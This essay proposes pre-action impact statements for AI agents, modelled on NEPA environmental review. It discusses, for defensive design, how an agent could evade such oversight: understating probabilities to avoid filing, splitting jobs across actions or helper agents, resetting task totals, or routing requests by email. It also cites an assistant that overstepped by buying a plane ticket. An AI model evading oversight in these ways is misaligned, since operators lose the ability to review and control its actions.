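# What environmental impact assessment suggests about requiring AI agents to file impact statements before they act

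## How impact assessment works and what an agent's statement would contain

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the procedure of predicting a project's environmental effects before anyone approves it. For projects with significant effects, the procedure produces a full written report, the environmental impact statement (EIS). The United States became the first country to require such reports by law when the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect on 1 January 1970. Most countries have since adopted some version of the procedure.

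An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step direction. Agents now send messages, change databases, spend money and delete files, and some of the damage they do is irreversible. A rule borrowed from environmental law would require an agent to file a short declaration before it acts, describing the planned action, its expected effects and how someone could undo them. Whether such a rule would work is partly an empirical question, and more than fifty years of environmental practice provides relevant evidence.

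### Why Congress passed NEPA

In the 1950s and 1960s, federal agencies planned dams, highways and power projects under laws that gave most of them no environmental duties. Supporters of a national environmental policy argued that these agencies had neither the mandate nor the motive to weigh environmental harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2011). Senator Henry Jackson, who introduced the Senate bill in 1969, came to think that declaring a policy would change little by itself. At a hearing that April, the political scientist Lynton Caldwell urged him to add an "action-forcing" requirement that agencies include in their proposals an evaluation of the environmental effects.

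Jackson's amendment at first called for a "finding" by the responsible official that the agency had studied and considered the impact. House and Senate negotiators replaced the finding with a "detailed statement" and required certain other agencies to review it. This mattered because an official can sign a finding without having studied anything, whereas a detailed statement gives outsiders something to check. An AI agent that only fills in a box marked "risks considered: yes" has produced the equivalent of a finding, which outsiders can't check.

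The Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress foresaw how central the impact statement would become. The legislative history is unclear on this, and most of the early debate concerned the policy declaration and a new White House advisory body, the Council on Environmental Quality.

### From screening to decision

NEPA applies to "major Federal actions", which include projects that a federal agency carries out itself and many private projects that it funds or permits. Screening, the step that decides which actions need a statement, comes first. Congress's text of the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) gives an agency four ways out of preparing any document:

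- the action is not a final one in the legal sense;
- the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that an agency has exempted from individual study because they normally have no significant effect;
- preparing the document would clearly conflict with another law;
- the agency has no discretion to take environmental factors into account.

If none of these applies, the agency considers whether the action has a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the environment. If it does, the agency must write a full statement. If it does not, or if nobody knows, the agency prepares an environmental assessment, a shorter study to determine whether a full statement is necessary. Ignorance about an action's effects therefore leads to more study, at least on paper, rather than an exemption.

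Most environmental assessments end in a finding of no significant impact, so no full statement is written. Agencies also issue "mitigated" findings. Suppose a planned road would drain a marsh, and the agency considers that effect significant. If the sponsor promises culverts to keep the water flowing, the agency can conclude that the remaining effect is minor and that no full statement is required. The agency has then accepted a promise in place of a full study, and its finding holds only if the sponsor keeps that promise after approval.

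When the agency does need a full statement, it publishes a notice of intent and invites comments on alternatives and impacts. Staff, consultants or the project's sponsor then write a draft. The law prescribes the contents:

- the foreseeable effects of the action;
- the adverse effects that nobody could avoid if it went ahead;
- a reasonable range of alternatives, with the harm from doing nothing where that is one of them;
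- the relation between short-term uses and long-term productivity;
- any "irreversible and irretrievable" commitments of federal resources.

Under the regulations that governed the procedure from 1978 until 2025, the agency published its draft and took comments for at least 45 days. Other agencies with relevant expertise had to comment. The agency then answered the comments in a final statement and normally waited another 30 days before deciding. It published a record of decision that named the option it had chosen, the alternatives it had weighed and the measures it would take to limit harm. Since December 1970 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a separate duty to examine the statements and publish its view. It can refer a proposal it considers unsatisfactory to the Council on Environmental Quality.

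NEPA does not forbid the harm at any point in this sequence. The Congressional Research Service explains that an agency that has adequately identified and evaluated the damage may decide that other benefits outweigh it and go ahead. Prohibitions come from other statutes, such as the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. Agencies often use the NEPA process as an "umbrella" to show compliance with all of these laws at once, so many people think NEPA contains limits that it does not.

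For AI agents, too, a duty to declare an action is separate from a power to refuse it. Environmental law puts the two in different statutes. A company that deploys agents could combine them by giving a reviewer (the person or system that reads a statement) authority to allow, change or refuse the action. It could also keep them separate, using fixed permissions to block some actions whatever the statement contains. Evidence about NEPA mostly concerns the duty to declare, so it should not be read as evidence about a system with a power to refuse.

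### What has changed since 2023

Complaints about length and delay have driven a series of reforms. In 2023 Congress wrote page limits and deadlines into NEPA itself, and in July 2025 it added a faster track for sponsors who pay 125% of the expected cost of preparing or supervising the document.

| Document | When an agency prepares it | Page limit | Ordinary deadline | Deadline after a fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
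| Environmental impact statement | Significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | 150, or 300 for extraordinary complexity | 2 years | 1 year from the notice of intent |
| Environmental assessment | No such effect is foreseeable, or its significance is unknown | 75 | 1 year | 180 days from payment |

The page limits exclude citations and appendices. After consulting the applicant, an agency can extend an ordinary deadline by as much time as it needs to finish, and a sponsor can ask a court to impose a schedule on an agency that has missed a deadline. The page limits and deadlines are much stricter than past practice. White House economists put recent impact statements at about 1,700 pages and 4.2 years on average, as EconoTimes reported in *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). If that page count includes appendices, the main texts were shorter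 and therefore closer to the limit.

The government-wide regulations no longer exist. They rested on a 1977 order by President Carter, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality concluded that without the order it might lack authority to bind other agencies, and it withdrew the regulations in February 2025. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 8 January 2026, confirmed the withdrawal. The Council received about 108,000 submissions during the comment period, some 90,000 of them form letters, and none changed its conclusion. In May 2025, the Supreme Court also told lower courts to defer to agencies' reasonable judgements about what a statement should cover.

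Each agency now follows its own procedures, so the steps of draft, comment and reply, which used to be the fixed centre of the process, depend heavily on which agency is in charge. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program tracked these procedures up to April 2026 in *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately*. Under the new procedures, publishing a draft statement is generally optional, the public has fewer chances to comment, and agencies may not conduct new research to complete a review. Several departments, including Energy and Defense, moved much or all of their procedure out of regulations and into non-binding guidance. In June 2026, the EPA proposed what it called "minor changes" to its own procedures (Guillén 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*).

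President Trump signed a further overhaul of NEPA, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 3 December 2026, as the White House announced in *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The act also amends several other environmental and energy laws. According to EconoTimes, it provides for environmental assessments to be completed within one year and impact statements within two, and it gives agencies 180 days, until about the start of June 2027, to change their procedures.

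The bill's sponsors say it preserves environmental safeguards. Before the Senate amended the text in November, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) argued in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* that the bill would effectively repeal NEPA by widening the exclusions, letting state or tribal reviews replace federal ones, and making what remained unenforceable in court. NRDC (2026), an environmental campaign group, took the amendment into account and still opposed the bill, though it welcomed the parts on electricity transmission.

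It is too early to know which side is right about the new Act. Either way, the older regime is more useful for thinking about AI agents, because researchers have had decades to study it. Most of what they know about forecasts, copied text and follow-up comes from the years when the 1978 regulations applied.

### What an agent would file

There is no sharp line between an agent and other software. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can reach harder goals, work in more complicated and varied surroundings, adapt better to surprises and act with less human help or supervision.

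Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer of the model, the company that built the assistant, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one human or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. In what follows, that entity is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys an agent and answers for it.

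A pre-action impact statement is a structured declaration that an agent files before it acts. It needs eight fields, several of which have counterparts in the contents NEPA requires for an environmental impact statement.

The *action* field gives the exact operation, in a form that a machine could execute. *Objects touched* lists every file, account, record or machine that the operation will alter. Both fields need to be precise because a vague entry such as "clean up storage" would match almost any execution log (a record, kept outside the agent's control, of what it did and what changed). With precise entries, the log can show whether the agent kept to its list.

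The agent would give quantities and probabilities for the *expected effects* of its action. NEPA requires a description of foreseeable effects but not numbers. With enough forecasts of 2%, reviewers can check whether the effects occurred about 2% of the time. A forecast of "unlikely" can hardly ever be shown to be wrong because it doesn't specify a rate.

*People affected* includes those who never dealt with the agent, such as a colleague whose report uses a database the agent is about to alter. *Alternatives considered* should include doing nothing and explain why the agent rejected the other options. *Way to undo it* corresponds to NEPA's irreversible commitments. It gives the procedure for reversing the action, its cost and how long it will still work, or states that no procedure exists.

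*Uncertainty* is separate from the probabilities and covers where the figures came from, what the agent could not check and which assumption would do the most damage if it were false. NEPA requires an agency to do new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are reasonable. This limit makes sense when a survey of fish stocks takes two seasons. It is much harder to justify when an agent could query a usage record in a few seconds, and a rule for agents could require that check.

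Finally, an *expiry time* sets when the declaration lapses. Under NEPA, an agency may similarly rely on a broad programme-level study for five years, unless there are substantial new circumstances, and must then re-evaluate it. Computer systems change faster than the environments these studies cover, so an agent's declaration might last hours or minutes.

### One assessment per system or one statement per action

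Most AI impact assessments so far have evaluated systems. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known early model in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University. Under their proposal, a public agency would complete an assessment before acquiring any automated decision system, such as a tool for predicting crime or scoring teachers. They openly modelled the idea on the EIS, which they said had not solved environmental degradation but had made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informed the public.

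Under their procedure, an agency first publishes its definition of an automated decision system. It then discloses the purpose, reach and timetable of each system, assesses it for error, bias and harm, and proposes a plan for outside researchers to examine it. The public then comments, and people who think the assessment inadequate can challenge it. The agency later renews the assessment. Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to follow this procedure however they acquired a system, because some systems bypass ordinary purchasing. The data company Palantir, for instance, gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council.

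Later versions keep the same unit. Canada's government requires its agencies to complete a checklist-style assessment for the algorithms they use, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template* applies the approach to agents, using one form for each deployment. The assessor records the agent's purpose, the people its actions affect, the types of decision it makes and whether each type is reversible. Other fields cover data sources, fairness tests, a kill switch and a procedure for rolling back changes. The form ends with signatures and a date for the next review, though a new version of the agent or an incident can trigger an earlier review.

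A form of this kind can establish that an agent has permission to delete storage, that deletion is irreversible and that somebody must approve it, but not whether the volumes the agent is about to delete hold anything that matters. Microsoft's template has a table of "approval gates", with a financial transaction above $10,000 as its sample entry. These gates specify when the operator should stop the agent, but not what the approver should read at that point. A statement for each action would provide that information.

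In this respect, the per-action statement is closer to NEPA than AI Now's proposal is, because NEPA applies to actions. Reisman and colleagues treated the purchase of a system as the action. That is reasonable for a scoring tool that does the same thing every day, but it suits agents less well because they are meant to act without anyone specifying their behaviour in advance. NEPA also offers a way to combine system-level and per-action assessment. A federal agency can study a whole programme once and then rely on that analysis in shorter documents for individual projects. An operator could likewise describe an agent's permissions, safeguards and typical errors in one system-level assessment, so that the agent would file only what is specific to each action.

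Some tools already produce parts of such a statement. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can show a plan before they start work and ask for permission before they run a command. Terraform, a program for managing cloud infrastructure, can list what it would create, change or destroy before it does so. Amazon's cloud service offers a "dry run" when a user deletes a storage volume, but this checks only whether the user has permission, not whether anyone needs the data. Tools like these partly fill in the first two fields, the action and the objects touched. They do not usually give probabilities, identify the people affected or explain how to reverse the result.

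Shavit and colleagues recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, such as a large irreversible payment, but they leave open how to give the approver enough context to understand the consequences. They also warn that a person who must approve many actions will spend little time on each, until approval becomes a rubber stamp. For less serious actions that are easier to reverse, they suggest a ledger that the user can inspect afterwards.

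They observe that an agent that has to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to invent reasons, which favours requiring a statement before the act. Filing early does not solve this problem, because models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down, and a statement may have little to do with what produced the action. But its forecasts are fixed before the outcome is known, so an operator can test them against events without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning.

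### An invented example: forty storage volumes

The following case and its figures are invented. A company tells an agent to cut its cloud costs. The agent finds 40 storage volumes, the cloud equivalent of hard disks, that appear to be unused, and proposes to delete them. A volume counts as "in use" if someone still needs its data, even if no machine is currently reading it.

| Field | The agent's entry |
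|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete 40 storage volumes |
| Objects touched | Volumes 1 to 40, with identifiers attached; no running machine has any of them connected |
| Expected effects | Saving of $600 a month. Each volume has a 2% chance of being in use, and losing a live one costs $5,000. Expected loss $4,000; chance of losing at least one live volume 55% |
| People affected | Any team with data on the volumes, and customers who depend on that team |
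| Alternatives considered | Do nothing: no loss and no saving. Copy the volumes first and keep the copies for 30 days: costs $200. Ask the owners and wait a week: delays the saving |
| Way to undo it | None; deletion is permanent and no copies exist |
| Uncertainty | The 2% comes from 90 days of access records, so data that someone reads once a year would look unused. The 55% assumes that the volumes are independent of one another |
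| Expiry time | 24 hours after filing |

The figures in the third row follow from a 2% chance that each of the 40 volumes is live. The expected number of live volumes is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8, and the expected loss is 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000, which would take almost seven months of savings to recover. The chance that all 40 are unused is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so there is a 55% chance of destroying at least one live volume: about 36% for exactly one, 14% for two and 5% for three or more. A reviewer who saw only that the agent was 98% sure about each volume would probably approve, even though deleting the whole batch is more likely than not to destroy something a colleague needs.

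The note on independence matters as much as the percentages. Suppose all 40 volumes belong to a single archive that the finance team opens once a year, so either all of them are live or all are unused. The expected loss is still $4,000, but there is now a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing $200,000. A small firm might accept the risk if the volumes were independent but refuse it here, and it couldn't tell from the expected loss alone which risk it faced.

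The cheapest improvement is in the row of alternatives. For $200, the company could copy the volumes first and have 30 days to restore anything that somebody missed. That would not protect an archive that nobody opens until the spring. If the agent added the copies to its proposal and the reviewer approved it on that basis, the approval would resemble a mitigated finding under NEPA. The reviewer would be relying on the copies as the highway agency relied on the culverts, and would need to confirm before the first deletion that all 40 copies existed and could be restored.

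## Which actions should require a statement

Most actions under an impact assessment law never reach the stage of a written forecast, so much of what the law achieves depends on screening. Federal agencies do not routinely count their smaller NEPA reviews, and the usual government-wide figures are an estimate by the Council on Environmental Quality. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports this estimate as about 95% categorical exclusions, under 5% environmental assessments and under 1% full statements.

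The data are better for energy. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a study for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, examined about 32,000 energy-related reviews and found that 91% were exclusions. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management, the two agencies with the most complete records.

Critics of NEPA object that such percentages are a poor guide to large projects. *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) argues that exclusions for hiring and picnics inflate the total, and that energy infrastructure very rarely qualifies for one. The first point is fair, but the second is hard to reconcile with the 91%, although that figure also includes research grants, administrative tasks and small changes to existing plants. Zapatka and Landau found that solar projects with more generating capacity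 were more likely to get a fuller review, so screening does roughly sort them by size. Their data cannot show whether an agency was right to exclude any particular action.

Federal agencies now have more than 2,000 categorical exclusions (CEs) to choose from. The White House calls its current policy "CE-first" in the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Issues Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* (2026). In the guidance itself, *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026), Katherine Scarlett, who chairs the Council, tells agencies to look for an exclusion before they start any longer document. An agency may exclude a class of actions that "normally" has no significant effect, and Scarlett interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not".

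An agency can justify a new exclusion by pointing to earlier environmental assessments that predicted no significant impact. It may add data on what happened afterwards, but it isn't required to collect any. An exclusion can therefore rest on forecasts that nobody has compared with the results. The word "normally" also refers only to how often harm occurs, not to how bad it could be.

### The Deepwater Horizon well

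On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded above an exploratory well in 4,992 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people, and about 4.1 million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. A year earlier the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed and supervised drilling, had approved BP's exploration plan under a categorical exclusion.

The agency had studied the environment at length before that. Alexander (2011), in *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a report for Congress, counts four reviews that covered the well:

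- a full statement on the national leasing programme, in April 2007;
- a full statement on a group of lease sales in the Gulf, in the same month;
- an environmental assessment of the particular lease sale, in October 2007;
- the exclusion for BP's exploration plan, in April 2009.

The first of these assumed a large spill from a platform would be 1,500 barrels, based on past spills, and did not consider the effects of a bigger one. It concluded that oil from a deepwater spill of that size was unlikely to reach places it could seriously damage, such as beaches and turtle nesting sites. At its highest estimated flow, 62,000 barrels a day, the well released 1,500 barrels in about 35 minutes.

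The second statement considered spills of more than 10,000 barrels, but the agency still did not regard a catastrophic spill as reasonably foreseeable. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010), the agency had calculated the odds from spills in US waters. The calculation therefore left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican offshore well that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months.

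When BP's exploration plan arrived, the reviewers assumed that the earlier documents had covered spills. They checked the effects of routine operations on shipwrecks, marine sanctuaries and seabed features, but did not analyze a spill at the site. The plan gave a worst-case spill of 162,000 barrels a day. Other staff at the agency compared that figure with BP's oil spill response plan, but the environmental review did not include it.

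The exclusion covered exploration plans in the central and western Gulf unless they involved "relatively untested deep water", new or unusual technology, or certain other hazards. The Council found that the exclusions the agency used for the well dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. According to Alexander, the agency's paperwork contained explicit findings about archaeological sites and certain seabed communities, but none about the other exceptions, one of which concerned highly uncertain effects.

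The law also gave the agency only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, and the Council supported asking Congress to remove that limit. The deadline can't be the whole explanation, because, as Alexander points out, the agency wrote environmental assessments for exploration plans in other regions. Later approvals for the same well were even quicker. On 15 April 2010, five days before the explosion, the agency approved a revised drilling permit on the day BP applied for it.

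The Council did not judge whether the individual analyses were adequate. It recommended that the agency reconsider its exclusions given the growing risks of deepwater drilling, analyse unlikely but catastrophic spills, and carry promised safeguards forward from one document to the next. The agency's successor stopped using the exclusion for exploration plans during its review.

A test based on what "normally" happens would still exempt such a well. The agency's studies found that there were about seven blowouts per 1,000 wells and that 21% of blowouts released oil or drilling fluid. Together, these figures suggest a release from roughly 1.5 wells in 1,000, so drilling is harmless in this respect "considerably more often than not". But if, to use invented figures, one well in 10,000 caused $10 billion of damage, the average loss across all wells would be $1 million per well.

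The safeguard for unusual cases has also weakened. In 2010 the Council said an exclusion was available only when no "extraordinary circumstances" applied. Under Scarlett's guidance, an agency that finds such circumstances may still use the exclusion if it considers a significant effect unlikely, or if it changes the action to avoid one. For AI agents, an operator's list of exempt actions could go out of date much faster than the Gulf exclusions did. A rule that exempts everything in a "temporary" folder is safe only until a colleague stores something valuable there, so each exemption needs an expiry date as well as a limit on size.

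### Splitting an action into parts

A proponent can also avoid a statement by dividing one action into parts small enough to escape review, which NEPA lawyers call segmentation. A highway department might build a 40-mile road as eight five-mile projects and find that none has a significant effect. The 1978 regulations barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking an action "down into small component parts", and required them to study "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not proceed without the other, or if both were parts of a larger action that justified them. Courts often ask whether each part has "independent utility", meaning it would be worth doing even if the others never happened.

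*Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, lists four 2025 appeals under this heading, and agencies won all of them. Three were against the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines. In two of these, the court allowed the Commission to leave out another facility (a state-regulated one in the first, a gas turbine in the second) because the Commission had no authority over it. In the fourth appeal, the Army Corps of Engineers was allowed to limit its analysis to the project that needed a permit and ignore wider activity that depended on other people's decisions.

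The remaining appeal, also against the Commission, comes closest to ordinary splitting. The Commission had reviewed a pipeline expansion without assessing the replacement of compressors, the machines that push gas along the pipe. The court accepted that the replacements were "separate, independent projects". It relied on a May 2025 Supreme Court decision that allows agencies to draw "manageable lines" around what they study. In that case, the agency reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to assess the oil wells and refineries the railway would serve.

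In the other three appeals, someone outside the agency controlled the other part of the work. A company that runs its own agents has authority over all of them, so it cannot make the same argument.

Plaintiffs did better in a case about cumulative effects, the combined effects of several projects on the same place. After a wildfire, the US Forest Service reduced a forest restoration project by 69% and created a second project for the burnt land. The appeals court let it shrink the first project but required it to consider the effects of the two together, because the second was reasonably foreseeable. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the projects were one action. This approach suits AI agents better than the connected-actions test, because an operator can add up effects without deciding what counts as a single action. But the decision came before the railway ruling, and the Council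 has since withdrawn the regulations that included cumulative effects as a category, so later plaintiffs may find such arguments harder to win.

### When a plan becomes an action

Even if an agency has not split a project, it may be unclear when there is an action to review. The Supreme Court is considering this question in a case from Guam. Andersen Air Force Base disposes of old munitions by burning and detonating them on Tarague Beach, above the aquifer that supplies most of the island's drinking water. In 2021 the Air Force applied to renew its hazardous-waste permit without first doing a NEPA review, and a local environmental group, Prutehi Guåhan, sued.

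The trial court dismissed the suit, partly because it did not consider the application a final agency action, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, according to the legal archive Oyez. The appeals judges split 2–1. Greenberg Traurig's *Supreme Court Poised to Opine on Threshold for Administrative Procedure Act Review* explains that the majority held that the decision to seek renewal was final and that the Air Force should have done the NEPA review before it applied.

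The justices heard the case on 7 October 2026. Howard University News Service's *From Tarague Beach to the Supreme Court* reports that the government's lawyer, Sopan Joshi, called the outcome a "moving target" until regulators act on the application. He warned that early lawsuits could multiply as the terms changed. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether that meant the Air Force's action would never be final or reviewable, and Joshi replied that the application itself never would be. Justice Sotomayor worried about waiting too long, because a court that later found the review overdue might undo years of work. Justice Kavanaugh thought it "completely counterintuitive" to finish the permit process before starting a NEPA review.

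Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reports that the justices seemed wary of making the group wait until regulators approve the permit. Their ruling could also affect whether a specialised permit process can replace NEPA review. The Court had not decided the case by early December 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Court Poised to Revisit NEPA and RCRA* expects a decision by the end of June 2027.

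When offshore drilling is reviewed in stages, each stage can leave a serious risk for another to assess. Alexander describes a ruling that a challenge to the review of the national leasing programme came too early, because the government had not yet made any irreversible commitment. The court suggested that objectors wait for the leasing stage. In an older Alaskan case, another court had held at the leasing stage that the government could put off considering a 100,000-barrel spill until drilling was closer. Yet when BP submitted its exploration plan, the reviewers relied on the leasing documents.

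An agent's work has stages too. It may draft a plan, request access, place a job in a queue and finally run it. If the agent files a statement while planning, the details can change before it acts, but if it files after the job has started, there may be nothing left to prevent. The statement should therefore come at the last point when the operator can still withdraw the action without consequence, and any later change should require a new one. The rule must also cover requests. Otherwise, an agent could ask an administrator by email to delete 40 volumes without filing a statement, because the agent's own action was only to send the email.

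### A trigger based on loss and reversibility

An operator can require an agent to file a statement whenever an action's expected loss, the probability of harm multiplied by its cost, exceeds a fixed amount. For the 40 storage volumes in the earlier example, a 2% chance of losing $5,000 on each deletion gives an expected loss of $100 per deletion and $4,000 for the whole job. With a threshold of $150, the agent must file if it submits the job as one action, but not if it submits 40 separate deletions.

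Expected loss is a weak test on its own because the agent supplies the probability. It could bring the expected loss for the whole job down to $150 by putting the chance that a volume is in use at 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. It would then file no statement, so no reviewer would see the estimate. An agent with no basis for an estimate should have to file, much as NEPA requires an environmental assessment when nobody knows whether an effect is significant.

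A limit on expected loss can also miss rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $100, the same as deleting one storage volume. A second limit, on the worst credible loss, would cover such risks. If that limit were $50,000, the agent would have to file a statement for the $100 million risk however unlikely it was. It would also have to file one for the storage job if all 40 volumes might belong to one live archive worth $200,000.

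Reversibility needs a separate test. Software can often establish whether a deletion is permanent or whether the data will stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, so the operator need not rely on the agent's own assessment. A lower threshold for irreversible actions is more practical than requiring a statement for all of them, which would include ordinary emails because they can't be unsent. With thresholds of $20 for irreversible actions and $150 for the rest, each permanent deletion in the example would need a statement, but a routine email would not.

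### Adding up losses across tasks and agents

The lower threshold would require a statement for these 40 deletions, but an agent could still avoid filing by splitting a job into smaller pieces or into reversible steps. To prevent this, the operator's software can keep a running total of expected loss. Before each action, it adds that action's expected loss, and if the total would pass the threshold, the agent must stop and file a statement for the rest of the job. With the $150 threshold, the first deletion would bring the total to $100 and the second would bring it to $200, so the agent could delete only one volume before it had to file.

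How well this works depends on whose actions the software adds together:

| Method | Each action alone | Running total per agent | Running total per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command deletes all 40 volumes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| One agent deletes them one by one | Missed | Caught at the second deletion | Caught at the second deletion |
| Forty agents delete one volume each | Missed | Missed | Caught at the second deletion |

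The last row matters because agents can start other agents to help them. To keep a total per task, every helper must carry the same task label as the agent that started it. The label has to come from the operator's system, because an agent that could open a new task for itself could reset its total.

Task labels do not catch every combination. Suppose one team's agent deletes a set of files because a backup exists, while another team's agent deletes the backup because the original files exist. Each deletion looks reversible on its own and has a sensible purpose, so even a test of independent utility would treat them as separate, but together they destroy the data. To prevent this, the software must also link actions by the objects they affect, which requires a record of which copies hold the same data and which systems depend on them.

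The rule should also set a period for the count. If the total resets every midnight, an agent can delete one volume a day for 40 days without filing. If it never resets, a harmless nightly clean-up with an expected loss of ten cents will reach $150 after about four years. For a job with an end, the total can run until the job is finished. For a standing job, the agent could file one statement for a period such as a month, with a limit on the loss it covers, and start a new count when the next statement is approved.

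The software can calculate a job's worst credible loss only if it has information on which objects might fail together. It cannot get that figure from a running total of expected loss.

### How many statements people can read

The strongest practical reason for a trigger is the number of actions agents take. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each statement, reading them all would take 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 63 people. If the trigger selects 1% of actions, the reviewer can read the resulting 100 statements in five hours. Running totals can reduce the reading further, because one statement for a whole job replaces dozens for its parts.

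This saving is worthwhile only if nearly all of the other 9,900 actions are harmless, so the operator needs to check some of them. A reviewer could examine 20 at random each day, which would take an hour. If she found nothing wrong in 30 days, she would have checked 600 actions. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as three in 600, or 0.5%, which would be about 50 harmful actions a day. Random checks would reveal that a trigger was failing badly much sooner than they could show that it was working well.

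Operators can do better by comparing execution logs with later events. If a colleague asks for a deleted file back, the software can trace the request to the action that deleted the file and check whether the agent filed a statement. Over time, operators would learn how often each exempt class of action causes harm. Federal agencies do not have to find this out before they create an exclusion.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

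Canada already uses a structured trigger for automated decisions. Since 2019 the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments, has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for new systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Officials answer roughly a hundred questions about such matters as the decision, the data and the people it affects. The answers earn points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels:

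| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A human |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for things like expert review and explaining decisions to the people affected. The questionnaire therefore does more than NEPA's screening, which mainly determines how much an agency must write. An operator could similarly let agents carry out low-scoring actions after filing a statement but require human approval for high-scoring ones.

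There is little evidence on whether departments comply with the requirement to publish their assessments. In 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, and only a small fraction had a published assessment. The missing assessments may not have been required, because the rule exempts older systems and many tools that play no part in decisions about individuals. Outsiders can't easily tell an exempt system from one whose owners never completed the form.

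The scoring also gives departments some control over their own duties. Officials answer a second set of questions about safeguards, and if they earn at least 80% of the available points, the system's impact score falls by 15%. A system that scores 55% is at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to about 47%, which is Level II, where the system may decide alone. The deduction rewards real safeguards, but it also gives a department whose system is just above the line a reason to overstate its safeguards.

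An operator can leave an agent less room for this by setting the cost of each type of loss itself and having its software test whether an action is reversible. The agent then supplies only the probability, and the operator can set a starting value for that from its own records. If four of the last 100 volumes that looked unused turned out to be live, the software can assume 4% until the agent provides evidence for a lower figure. Each deletion then has an expected loss of $200, and the agent must file a statement before it deletes even one volume.

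## How accurate the forecasts are

The 4% starting value for storage volumes came from the operator's record of earlier deletions. Environmental agencies seldom have such a record, because few return to finished projects to check the forecasts. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991), a paper on aquatic life, noted that scientists usually have to predict effects without ever testing their predictions. Most evidence on accuracy therefore comes from academic audits, which sample predictions and try to find out what happened.

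### What the audits found

A 1987 audit compared 239 forecasts from 29 US impact statements with the effects that followed. Few of the forecasts were wrong, and even fewer effects were unexpected. But only 30%, about 72 forecasts, were clearly close to the outcome. Almost as many avoided being judged wrong mainly because they were too vague to contradict.

The best British figures come from Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*. They visited the sites of 28 projects with planning permission, interviewed people and searched the documents. Of the 865 predictions they examined, they could check 488, or 56%. They rated 383 of these (79%) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. Across all 28 projects they found only six effects that nobody had predicted.

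The 79% describes only the predictions that somebody could check. Of all 865 predictions, 44% were accurate or nearly so, 12% were inaccurate and 44% are unknown. The true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 88%, depending on how many of the unchecked predictions came true. Wood and colleagues attributed the unchecked predictions to missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing. *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) had reported similar results from eight UK projects, probably an early part of the same research. Dipper could check 57% of 366 predictions, and nearly three-quarters of those were accurate. He classed 78% of the predictions as qualitative, meaning they described an effect without giving a number.

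Results from Australia are less consistent. Bailey and Hobbs, in *Environmental auditing*, found the accuracy of predictions about artificial waterways in Western Australia encouraging, but they lacked the monitoring data to follow up many of them. A 1991 review of 181 Australian impact statements by R. C. Buckley found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to *Who's assessing the assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer. This figure may not measure the same thing as the British 79%, which is a share of predictions, because "less than 50% accurate" could also describe how far the average prediction was from the real value.

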